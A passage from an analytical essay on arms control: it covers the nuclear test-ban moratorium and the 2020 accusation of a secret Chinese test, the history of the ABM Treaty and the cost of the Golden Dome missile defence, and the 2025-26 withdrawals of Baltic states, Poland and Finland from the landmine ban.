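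The idea that the ban froze an existing lead also does not explain why China signed. China probably did so partly because other states pressed it to and because it did not want to stand alone with India. It may also have expected to manage well enough with simulation and the results of its last tests. It signed in 1996 but has never ratified the treaty.

### The critics of 1999

Many American conservatives denied that simulation could replace tests. On 6 October 1999 six former secretaries of defense wrote to Senate leaders to oppose the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. One of them was Melvin Laird, who had helped to end the biological weapons programme thirty years earlier. The critics argued that nobody had proved that a substitute for testing would work, that confidence in ageing warheads would decline, and that other countries would cheat with small tests while the United States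 obeyed. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes for and 51 against, well short of the two-thirds it needed.

The vote is a poor measure of what senators thought about simulation. In a chapter of the white paper, Daryl Kimball writes that Republican leaders suddenly offered a vote after two years of delay and allowed only days for hearings. Sixty-two senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter asking to postpone the vote. Kimball supports the treaty, but the letter is solid evidence that many senators did not want to decide that week. Among opponents, hard-liners thought stewardship would never work and wanted to keep the option of modernising warheads, while moderates mostly thought it was not yet ready.

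The moderates' objection was reasonable in 1999, when the programme was only a few years old and its best machines were unfinished, but later reviews contradicted it. In 2002 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the United States could maintain its existing warheads without nuclear explosions if it provided enough money and skilled people. A second committee, in 2012, found the country better able to do so than ever before. It also judged that Russia and China could not deploy new kinds of strategic warhead that went beyond their past tests without several multi-kiloton explosions, which monitors would probably detect.

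These reviews are not completely independent of the JASON study, since the physicist Richard Garwin sat on all three panels and wrote a chapter of the white paper. But the laboratory directors have kept certifying the stockpile every year, under presidents of both parties, without asking for a nuclear test. No experiment can prove that an untested warhead will explode, as the critics said, but they seem to have underestimated how much confidence scientists could get by other means, at least for old designs.

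### A moratorium without a treaty in force

The United States has not resumed nuclear explosions, although the Senate rejected the treaty. Russia, which ratified it in 2000, has not resumed them either. Since 1998 only North Korea, which never signed, has openly tested, with six explosions between 2006 and 2017. The treaty's monitoring network detected all six, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). The CTBTO is the organisation that prepares for the treaty's entry into force.

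In November 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed a law that revoked Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Russian officials said they were only matching the United States, which had signed without ratifying, and that Russia would not test unless the United States did. The change had little direct effect on warheads, but it removed a political obstacle to a future test.

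On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an episode of the Arms Control Wonk podcast, that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests warheads. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile launches. Within days, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosion. Putin told his officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian test preparations.

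Three months later, the State Department's Thomas DiNanno explained the phrase in a speech in Geneva on 6 February 2026, which the UN circulated as DiNanno (2026), *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. He said that Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests. He repeated an older American charge that Russia had carried out small tests with a self-sustaining chain reaction. He also accused China of conducting a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, hiding it by decoupling, and preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons.

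A year after the announcement, the United States still hadn't set off a nuclear explosion. In late September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, complained that Trump's order to prepare for tests threatened the moratorium, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT (*Захарова*, 2026). On 30 September American scientists detonated a charge containing only chemical explosive under the Nevada desert. NNSA (2026) reported that the aim was to improve detection of decoupled nuclear tests by other countries.

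### The evidence of secret tests

Nobody outside the US government has confirmed the accusation against China. In a second statement, Floyd (2026) said the monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question. The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far smaller, so the data could not establish their cause. Deep Cuts, a group of arms control specialists, places both events more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of China's old test site at Lop Nur.

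Other evidence is similarly inconclusive. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR found a signal that could fit an explosion, but that earthquakes can look the same, especially when only one good station has recorded the signal. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that satellite pictures neither support nor disprove the charge.

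China calls the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests. In an interview (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), China's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's first statement that the network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test. But the network is reliable only above 500 tons, so this doesn't rule out a smaller explosion.

Decoupling, or muffling a test by setting it off in a cavern, adds to the uncertainty. Liang cites the National Academy's 2012 report, which found that a cavern in hard rock would reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton test would then look like one of roughly 8 to 15 tons. Seismologists can sometimes recognise explosions that small at a site where they have records of earlier tests, and the tester could not be sure in advance how well the cavern would work.

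### Who would gain from testing now

The tests that matter most to the United States are the hardest to hide. The JASON panel saw little use for explosions under about 500 tons, roughly the yield at which the monitoring network becomes reliable, and thought a serious repair might need a test of more than 10 kilotons. In the bargaining model, G is small for tests a state could easily conceal, and τ is high for tests that would bring a large gain. This probably helps explain why a moratorium without inspections has lasted so long.

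The pattern fits less well for a country with less testing experience. According to Liang, the 2012 report said that secret tests of less than 100 tons could help a state check safety and develop simple low-yield bombs. Tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help it improve its designs, check some untested ones, and confirm that compact warheads work. Garwin had argued in 2000 that very small tests would be useless to Russia and China because both had already deployed thermonuclear weapons. His argument may still hold for tests far smaller than the Hiroshima bomb if a country is content with its old designs, but it is less convincing if the country wants new ones.

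China appears to be such a country. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that it has about 600 warheads and is producing more for new missiles, and DiNanno expects it to have over 1,000 by 2030. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from a Polish foreign policy institute, says that China is making progress on miniaturised warheads, which small tests could help to develop. The value of testing has therefore probably risen most for China. If the American charge is true, the country with the most to gain from testing has already broken the moratorium, although its attempt to hide the test would suggest that it still wanted to avoid doing so openly.

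The case is weaker for Russia. Its new weapons include a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a long-range torpedo, which are new ways to deliver a warhead and don't obviously need a new warhead design. An open Russian test might be more useful as a threat than as an experiment.

The United States has the least to learn from another test of its existing warheads. That could change if it wanted radically new ones, since JASON's conclusions assumed that it would not. DiNanno has said that the United States may develop new shorter-range nuclear forces, though it could arm them with existing designs. Losey (2025), in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*, reports that specialists expect other countries to follow an American test with their own and catch up. An American test could therefore leave the United States weaker relative to them, even if it produced useful data.

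The treaty is not in force, and countries seem to keep to the moratorium more from fear of prompting others to test than because of the law. This fear deters the United States more than it does China, and deters open tests more than secret ones. Better monitoring could partly compensate where the deterrence is weaker. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the text of a speech by Kimball, proposes that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites to show that they are not conducting small explosions.

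The United States has been holding quiet talks with China about China's arsenal and suspected tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (October 2026) that the Trump administration was pushing for each country to let the other visit its nuclear sites. The test-ban treaty already provides for on-site inspections, but only after it enters into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

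## The ABM Treaty: a defence that could be overwhelmed

American officials accepted a complete test ban partly because scientists had other ways to keep old warheads reliable. In 1970 neither superpower had an alternative to interceptors for stopping a warhead in flight, but missile defence lost its value because each could launch more warheads than the other's interceptors could hit.

### How an attacker overwhelms interceptors

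An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptor missiles to destroy them. A long-range missile burns its engines for only a few minutes, then releases its payload to coast through space. With no air to slow it, a light decoy balloon shaped like a warhead follows the same path as a real one, so the defender has to tell the two apart or shoot at both. A missile with several warheads doesn't need decoys, because each warhead is a real threat.

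To illustrate the effect on costs, suppose a missile costs $20 million and an interceptor $5 million, and the defender fires two interceptors at each object in case one misses. These prices are hypothetical.

| What the $20 million missile carries | Interceptors needed | Cost to the defender | Defender's cost per attacker's dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead | 2 | $10 million | $0.50 |
| One warhead and nine convincing decoys | 20 | $100 million | $5 |
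| Ten warheads | 20 | $100 million | $5 |
| Ten warheads and twenty convincing decoys | 60 | $300 million | $15 |

If a missile costing *m* releases *w* objects that look dangerous, and the defender fires *s* interceptors at each one, at a price of *c* per interceptor, the defender spends *wsc*/*m* dollars for every dollar the attacker spends. When an interceptor costs $5 million, defence costs less than attack against a single warhead, but against ten the price would have to fall to $1 million for the two sides to spend equally.

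The example leaves out the cost of decoys, which are cheap compared with a missile, and of radars, which are expensive. It also leaves out the value of what the interceptors protect. A city is worth far more than $100 million, and a government might pay five times what its opponent pays if the opponent then stopped building. But the Soviet Union could afford to keep building. Missile silos are easier to defend than cities, because saving some silos preserves the power to retaliate, while one warhead that gets through can destroy a city.

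The physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe published the technical objections in *Scientific American* in March 1968. By then President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, already wanted limits. Maurer (2018) writes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that Johnson hoped to avoid an expensive and unpopular race in missile defences while he was paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes. He feared that conservatives would punish him if the United States held back alone, so he sought a treaty. Moscow would not discuss defences alone and proposed including offensive weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's history of the treaty. Washington agreed, but Johnson had left office by the time the talks opened in November 1969.

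### Why the Pentagon came round

Missile defence's low military value explains Johnson's position well, but not the views of the men who ran the Pentagon after he left office. Melvin Laird, who was defending chemical weapons in the same months, and his deputy, David Packard, thought the United States would be better at missile defence than any other country. Maurer reports that they expected American strengths in precision manufacturing, electronics and computing to produce a system far superior to any Soviet one. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, with a dozen sites across the country, to give cities and nuclear forces a limited defence against a Soviet or Chinese attack. Many defence officials saw it as the first step towards a better system.

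The State Department and the arms control agency opposed any deployment. Their leaders, William Rogers and Gerard Smith, thought defences would upset the balance with the Soviet Union. Interceptors could do this even if they were almost useless against a full Soviet attack, because they might still stop many of the few missiles that survived an American first strike. Their marginal value therefore depended on whether the United States had struck first. Soviet leaders might fear such a strike and feel pressure to launch first in a crisis.

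Opposition in Congress led the United States to seek a strict limit on missile-defence sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on money for Safeguard's first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. By the autumn Laird and Packard had concluded that they would not get twelve sites soon. They began to support a strict limit because it would hold the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress was willing to fund. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two bases for each side, and the Soviet delegation accepted the idea at once.

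Later events suggest that Laird and Packard hadn't changed their minds about the weapon. That summer the Senate debate suggested that Congress might pay for more sites if they protected only missile fields, and the Pentagon soon wanted to withdraw its concession. In 1971 it insisted that the United States have four bases to the Soviet Union's one, and the delegations spent most of a year discussing the idea before the Americans lowered their demand to two bases to one. The Pentagon then proposed surrounding each American silo with short-range interceptors, thousands in all, while the Soviet Union kept its single base at Moscow. Nixon and Henry Kissinger refused because they had decided that the Soviets would accept only equality.

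The treaty's sponsors in the Pentagon placed little value on the right to build a missile defence because Congress was unlikely to pay for one, not because they thought the technology had little value. They gave up that right in order to constrain the Soviet Union, which faced no similar legislative obstacle. This supports a weaker version of the claim that states limit weapons they do not much need, one in which the political obstacle is at least as important as the technical one.

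The two obstacles were related, however. Maurer notes that experts and much of the public had come to condemn missile defences by the late 1960s. Senators who objected to the cost or disliked the Pentagon could also argue that the defences were easy to overwhelm, which was one of the better arguments against them. It is impossible to tell from the vote alone how much each reason mattered.

Soviet motives are harder to establish because few of the documents are available. If Soviet leaders shared Laird's view of American technology, they had good reason to accept a limit quickly, since it would restrict a weapon worth more to their opponent than to them. Meselson had urged Washington to give up anthrax for much the same reason.

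### The terms of 1972 and 1974

Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It banned any defence of a whole country against long-range missiles and allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each site could have up to 100 interceptors, and the two had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States chose to defend its missile fields near Grand Forks, North Dakota.

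In the cost example, five ten-warhead missiles costing $100 million would exhaust a full site's 100 interceptors, which would have cost $500 million. The American site became active in October 1975, and the government shut it down within months because, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, it cost too much for the little protection it gave. The treaty did not require the closure. The decision is strong evidence that 100 interceptors were worth little to the United States, but much weaker evidence about the value of the thousands that Laird had wanted.

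Other clauses were meant to stop either side from preparing a national defence in secret. The parties could not develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. They could not build rapid-reload launchers, or interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead. Early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help to guide interceptors.

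Satellites could observe most of this, and the treaty was the first to forbid its parties to interfere with each other's satellites and similar means of monitoring. In July 1983 the United States announced that it had found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, some 800 kilometres from the nearest border. For years Moscow resisted American demands to dismantle it, but in September 1989 it agreed to do so without conditions. In the bargaining model's terms, detection was likely and a single radar offered little gain, so both sides could tolerate a violation while they argued about it.

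A complete ban would have been simpler to monitor, since any test would have been a violation, and some American officials wanted one for that reason. Laird and Packard preferred to keep the right to test, even at a greater risk of Soviet cheating. The treaty therefore allowed fifteen launchers at test ranges, testing of fixed land-based systems, and laboratory research of any kind. To separate legal activity from illegal, the negotiators had to define, for example, how powerful a search radar could be.

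The Pentagon and Kissinger's staff also insisted on a clause that let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Soviet negotiators and Smith's camp thought it unnecessary. People who regarded missile defence as inherently dangerous believed the limits should last forever, while those who saw it as an American advantage wanted to delay Soviet deployment until the technology was better and Congress friendlier. As Maurer puts it, the two groups had different time horizons, and the treaty could satisfy both for a while.

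### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for research into defences that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The most ambitious ideas in the resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), involved lasers, particle beams and weapons in space. The ABM Treaty allowed research on these technologies but seemed to prohibit testing them in orbit.

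In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty. The text banned space-based defences, but an attached statement required the two sides to discuss limits on any future system built on "other physical principles". American officials now argued that this statement covered lasers and similar devices, and that a party could therefore develop and test them anywhere, including in space, as long as it did not deploy them. On the older reading, a party could test such devices only in fixed systems on land. The negotiating record was ambiguous. Reagan kept SDI within the older reading but continued to claim that the broader one was correct. The Clinton administration dropped that claim in 1993.

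The ABM Treaty stayed in force under Reagan, although he badly wanted the kind of missile defence it banned. One reason is that SDI had little ready to test, so the treaty barely constrained the programme while its devices were still in laboratories. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Soviet negotiators proposed a ten-year commitment not to withdraw from the treaty and a ban on testing space-based components outside laboratories. Reagan rejected the testing ban because it might restrict SDI later.

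Supporters of nuclear disarmament had also come to support the treaty, arguing that neither side would make deep cuts in its missiles if the remaining ones had to get through a growing defence. In 1989 Moscow warned that it might withdraw from any agreement on offensive arms if the United States broke the ABM Treaty. This gave Washington another reason to stay in the ABM Treaty, whatever it thought of interceptors.

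### A smaller opponent

In January 1991 the United States announced it would redesign SDI to stop limited strikes instead of a massive Soviet attack. Even that plan included 1,000 interceptors in space and at least 750 on the ground. In September 1992 American negotiators gave Russia a draft amendment that would have allowed six sites with 150 interceptors each and unlimited testing. President Clinton withdrew it the next year.

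By the late 1990s the main worry was that North Korea, Iran or Iraq would build a few missiles able to reach the United States. Against such a threat, defences could become more valuable even if the interceptors did not improve. A country that can afford only a few single-warhead missiles falls in the first row of the table, where the defender spends less than the attacker. The United States was also far richer than any of these countries, so it could afford a defence even if it had to spend more than the attacker.

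On 17 March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 to deploy a national defence against limited attacks as soon as the technology allowed. Thirty years earlier it had split evenly on missile defence. Senators could support the bill without believing that the technology was ready, so the vote is better evidence that Americans wanted a defence than that one would work. Still, the treaty had become a greater constraint than it was in 1972, because it now prohibited a system that almost every senator said they wanted rather than one that Congress would probably not have funded.

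Clinton tried to amend the treaty. In January 2000 his negotiators gave Russia a draft that would have let each side defend its whole territory with 100 interceptors at one site. The United States planned to put its site in Alaska. The negotiators had already offered to help Russia finish an early-warning radar in Siberia and to share American radar data. The treaty already allowed that many interceptors, and Russia could easily have overwhelmed them. But the draft also allowed either side to ask for new talks from March 2001 if it needed a stronger defence. Russian officials refused to change the treaty, and may reasonably have seen the 100 interceptors as the first part of a larger defence, as Laird's colleagues had once seen Safeguard.

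The plan was also becoming more expensive. For months the Pentagon had quoted only the $12.7 billion it had budgeted up to 2005, but Boese (2000), in *Official Projections of NMD Costs Rise by Billions*, reported new government estimates nearly three to five times as high. Clinton left the decision to his successor.

### Bush leaves the treaty

George W. Bush promised as a candidate to offer Russia amendments to the treaty and to withdraw if Russia rejected them. According to the Arms Control Association, he never proposed any as president. In May 2001 he called for moving beyond the treaty, and in July an interceptor launched from the Marshall Islands hit a dummy warhead launched from California, 4,800 miles away. The Heritage Foundation's *The ABM Treaty, 1972-2001* (2001), a celebratory mock obituary, listed the test among the causes of death.

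A single hit, in a test the defenders had arranged themselves, was weak evidence for ending a 29-year-old treaty. The test showed that an interceptor could destroy a long-range warhead by colliding with it, whereas Safeguard's interceptors had carried nuclear warheads to make up for their inaccuracy. It did little to show whether interceptors could cope with decoys or a large attack.

Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and it took effect on 13 June 2002. He argued that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states, and that the hostility behind it had ended with the Soviet Union. The treaty's withdrawal clause allowed him to leave without breaking it, and several European governments have since left the landmine ban in the same way.

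The timing fits poorly with Gray's idea that agreements simply follow political relations. Washington accepted the limit when the Soviet Union was its main enemy, admittedly during a thaw, and dropped it when relations with Moscow were much better. Gray could answer that friends do not need arms control. But better relations seem to have mattered mainly because they made Russian objections less frightening. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which he said could overcome any new defence.

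The ABM Treaty did restrict the missile defences Bush wanted, but he could probably have waited some years to withdraw with little military disadvantage. Collina, in *Dumping the ABM Treaty*, written for the Arms Control Association ten years after the withdrawal took effect, argues that the United States could have continued developing its ground-based system inside the treaty. Acton (2021), in *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, adds that it could have put up to 100 interceptors in North Dakota, with about the same effect as the 44 it later placed in Alaska and California. Both have a point, but they make the treaty sound more permissive than it was. It prohibited a defence of the whole country wherever the interceptors stood, and in July 2001 the Pentagon's own review group had found that planned tests with ships' radars and an airborne laser could violate it. Collina's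 better argument rests on what happened after the withdrawal. The government cancelled the airborne laser, and after ten years it had still not tested its main ship-based interceptor against a long-range missile, which the treaty would have forbidden.

### How well the interceptors have worked

The government activated its new system in 2004. According to Acton, it had hit its target in 11 of 19 tests by December 2021. None of the targets had flown as fast as a North Korean missile aimed at the mainland United States, and no test had involved two or more long-range missiles arriving together or decoys that appeared realistic. The only test at night, when the sun did not light up the target, failed.

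Defenders of the system can reply that commanders would fire several interceptors at each warhead, but how much this would help depends on whether the interceptors fail independently. If they did, and each had the same chance of success as in the tests, four interceptors would all miss a warhead only about 3 percent of the time, and the 44 interceptors could deal with eleven warheads. But failures may well not be independent. If a decoy fools the system's sensors, all four interceptors may fly towards it, and firing four would then be hardly better than firing one.

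Lamb and Grego (2025) write in *Golden Dome* that the problem of decoys is as old as the treaty and that the Pentagon has made little progress on it. An American Physical Society study, which Lamb chaired and Grego co-chaired, concluded that the present system cannot be expected to work reliably within 15 years against more than a simple attack by a few relatively unsophisticated missiles. Collina reports that American intelligence agencies believed any country able to build a long-range missile could also build decoys.

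Supporters point to better results in the defence of Israel in April and October 2024, when Israel, the United States and their allies intercepted 70 to 80 percent of the ballistic missiles that Iran fired. Those missiles had medium range and conventional warheads, and the ABM Treaty had never restricted defences against them. A defence that lets a quarter of such missiles through can save many lives, but the same failure rate would be catastrophic against nuclear warheads.

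Missile defence was therefore worth more in 2002 than in 1972, but mainly against future opponents. When Bush left the treaty, neither North Korea nor Iran had a working missile that could reach the American mainland. North Korea now has such missiles, and Lamb and Grego (2026) write in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that it may soon be able to launch 20 of them, with several warheads each and sophisticated countermeasures. Even with two warheads per missile, that would be 40 warheads, while 44 interceptors could handle only eleven using four per warhead, so North Korea is moving from the table's first row towards its last.

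### What Russia and China built

The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have limited each side to 3,500 strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. The Russian parliament had made its approval of START II conditional on the survival of the ABM Treaty. START II had never entered into force, and Russia also complained that the United States had not ratified related agreements. The end of the ABM Treaty thus helped Russia keep the heavy multiple-warhead missiles that had made defence look hopeless.

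In 2018 Putin presented a gliding warhead that manoeuvres at very high speed, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and he called them a response to the end of the ABM Treaty. Acton believes him, noting that Russia first tested the glider in about 2004. But such a vehicle takes years to develop, so Russian engineers had probably started work before the treaty ended in 2002. The withdrawal may therefore have helped fund and justify the project more than it prompted it.

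China has put several warheads on some of its missiles, and in 2021 it tested a glider that travels part of the way in orbit. An American general has said China wants the weapons that survive a first strike to be able to penetrate American defences. China had reason to modernise its small and vulnerable force anyway, so nobody can say how much of its build-up the interceptors caused.

Both governments reacted to a system that could not stop their existing forces, seemingly because they were planning for what the United States might deploy in twenty years. A defence of little present value can thus provoke an expensive response if the opponent believes its value will rise. The treaty had also given some reassurance about future defences, which was hard to replace with promises.

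### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missile attacks of every kind, including those by Russia and China. Since 1999 American policy had been to defend against small attacks and deter large ones by threatening retaliation. Advocates of the broader defence say that the threats have grown beyond what that policy can handle. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* cites a 2022 Biden administration review that also found that offensive missiles were developing much faster than before.

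The plan, now called Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit that would attack missiles while their engines were still burning, before the warheads and decoys separated. If they worked, one hit would destroy all ten warheads in the cost example, which would remove the main reason attack has been cheaper than defence since the 1960s.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) put the price of a missile defence system like the one Trump ordered at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* quotes the details. Because satellites in low orbit keep moving, the United States would need 7,800 interceptors in orbit to have 20 within reach of a launch site at every moment, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles. Each interceptor would last about five years, so maintaining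 the constellation for 20 years would take roughly 30,000 satellites, at an average of $22 million each. The whole space layer would cost $743 billion.

An opponent could respond by launching twenty missiles at once from the same area, which would require roughly twice as many interceptors. The additional interceptors would cost about $660 billion at the same average price. Even if each of the ten extra missiles cost $2 billion, a hundred times the price in the earlier example, the defender would spend about 33 times as much as the attacker.

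An attacker can also use missiles whose engines burn for less time, which gives interceptors less time to reach them. Liquid-fuelled missiles burn for four to five minutes and solid-fuelled ones for about three. The physicists estimated that stopping four liquid-fuelled North Korean missiles would take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit, under favourable assumptions, and that stopping ten solid-fuelled ones would take about 40,000. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) conclude in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that Russia and China could easily deploy other effective countermeasures.

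Any savings beyond the budget office's estimate for the space layer would have to come from the interceptors themselves. The estimate already assumed a launch price of $500 per kilogram, lower than today's, and launches made up less than 5 percent of the total. Arms Control Today reports that some supporters nevertheless argue that cheap rockets have made space interceptors affordable.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, rejects the budget office's figures and says his design will cost $185 billion over ten years. The two estimates cover different periods and probably different systems. The Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on the design, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap comes from a more modest plan.

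The plan appears to have become more modest. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), Guetlein said in September 2026 that the first stage, due in 2028, would combine existing systems to protect against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a smaller state. A second stage with new technology would follow by 2035. The case for defence against a small attack is stronger than the cost ratio suggests. If an enemy cannot be sure that two or three missiles will get through, it has to launch many more or none, and a larger launch brings a greater risk of full retaliation. But attacks that count as limited can still be large. Lamb and Grego cite estimates of a dozen missiles with 60 warheads for a coercive strike by Russia or China, and about 100 warheads for an unauthorised launch from one Russian submarine.

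Congress has again become an obstacle, though this dispute is more about how to fund a defence than whether to have one. The administration asked for $17.1 billion for 2027 through a special one-time bill and only $398 million through the regular budget. In November the Republican-led Senate appropriations committee offered to add $9.4 billion to the regular amount and demanded an independent cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The committee said it supported the project but that the funding method threatened its success.

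Twelve companies have passed the first ground tests of parts for the space interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Guetlein has told Congress that what happens after those tests will depend on cost. If the military cannot build the interceptors affordably, he said in remarks reported by Defense One (2026), "we will not go into production".

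## Landmines and cluster munitions: withdrawal after value returned

Five European governments left the 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines because Russia, an old opponent, had become dangerous again, whereas George W. Bush had left the ABM Treaty to defend the United States against new opponents.

An antipersonnel mine contains between 10 and 250 grams of explosive and goes off under the pressure of a footstep, whether a soldier's or a civilian's. Armies lay these mines to slow attackers and steer them onto ground that the defenders' guns already cover. Countries that join the Ottawa Treaty, which bans these mines, promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer them. They must also destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. Anti-tank mines, which need the weight of a vehicle to set them off, remain legal.

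### The case that mines achieved little

Campaigners for a landmine ban had to persuade defence ministries as well as the public. At an international conference on conventional weapons in 1995 and early 1996, many delegations resisted even strict limits on mines, usually because their defence ministries considered them highly effective, but few offered any evidence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had supported a total ban since February 1994, commissioned a study of what mines had done in war. Patrick Blagden, a British brigadier who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance, wrote the main text.

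Blagden examined 26 conflicts since 1940 for the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), using only open sources. He found none in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. At best they had "marginal tactical value", meaning slight value, under demanding conditions. Armies seldom laid them as their own doctrine required. Doing so was expensive, because soldiers had to mark, watch and maintain each minefield. It also endangered the army's own troops and restricted their movements. Blagden thought fences, direct fire and better observation could do much of what mines did.

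In February 1996 the ICRC presented the study to a meeting of active and retired officers from eight countries, who unanimously endorsed its conclusions. National military experts at an ICRC meeting in January 1994 had unanimously taken the opposite view, that mines were a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative and that irregular forces were to blame for the harm to civilians. Neither meeting's agreement proves much. The 1994 experts relied on doctrine and offered little evidence. The 1996 officers had long experience of mine warfare, but they spoke in a personal capacity at the invitation of an organisation that had already decided what it wanted.

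Blagden's evidence was better than anything the defence ministries had produced, but he judged antipersonnel mines by whether they had decided wars, which few infantry weapons have done by themselves. A minefield that delays an attack by an hour may still be worth having. He also noted that public records contain little about the mines, so successes may have gone unrecorded. The study is good evidence that armies often misused mines and that mines did not decide wars, but weaker evidence that an army would lose nothing by giving them up. Canada led the negotiations, yet in October 1999, almost two years after it signed, Friesen (1999) was still trying to determine for its defence department whether the mines had a significant effect on a modern battlefield.

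### Who stayed outside

Canada took the negotiations out of the UN's usual forum, where any state could block agreement, and 122 countries signed the Ottawa Treaty in December 1997. Hermon and Siekierski (2026), in *The Future of the Ottawa Treaty*, list China, Russia and the United States among the military powers that never joined. India and Israel also stayed out. The United States said it still needed mines in Korea, and Finland, which has a long border with Russia, joined only in 2012. This pattern suggests that military value influenced who signed, since countries that thought an invasion was plausible were slower to give up mines.

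The same five powers have not joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters many small bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode on landing and can then kill whoever disturbs them, much as a mine can.

The landmine ban may have restrained some countries outside it. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that the United States made no new antipersonnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none of the prohibited types until it supplied them to Ukraine in 2024. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended some of that restraint on 2 December 2025, when he removed the geographical limits on American use.

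### Five withdrawals

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and has used antipersonnel mines extensively there. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Treaty, which bans these mines. Finland's government began preparing to withdraw on 1 April, and its parliament later approved the withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*. Latvia's parliament voted to withdraw on 16 April, according to Carleton University's *Canada, Latvia and the Ottawa Treaty*.

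| Country | First political step | Formal notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 18 March 2025 | Late June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Latvia | 18 March 2025 | Late June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 18 March 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 1 April 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 18 March 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania had also left the cluster-munition ban in 2025. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* treats this as part of the same dangerous trend.

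In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), the ministers wrote that the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". They also wanted to send a message that their countries would use every necessary measure to defend themselves. They did not claim that mines work well. Poland's defence minister said separately that the country could not be put in a "straitjacket".

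Finland gave more specific military reasons. Its armed forces had concluded that mines would slow an attacker, reduce Finnish casualties and suit a conscript army because they are simple to use, according to Radio Canada International's *Finland leaves Ottawa mine ban treaty, citing geopolitical security concerns*. President Alexander Stubb acknowledged that Finland faced no immediate military threat. In his *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb*, he cited the long border with Russia, which had never accepted the ban, and how Russia was fighting in Ukraine. He promised Finland would keep its mines in storage in peacetime.

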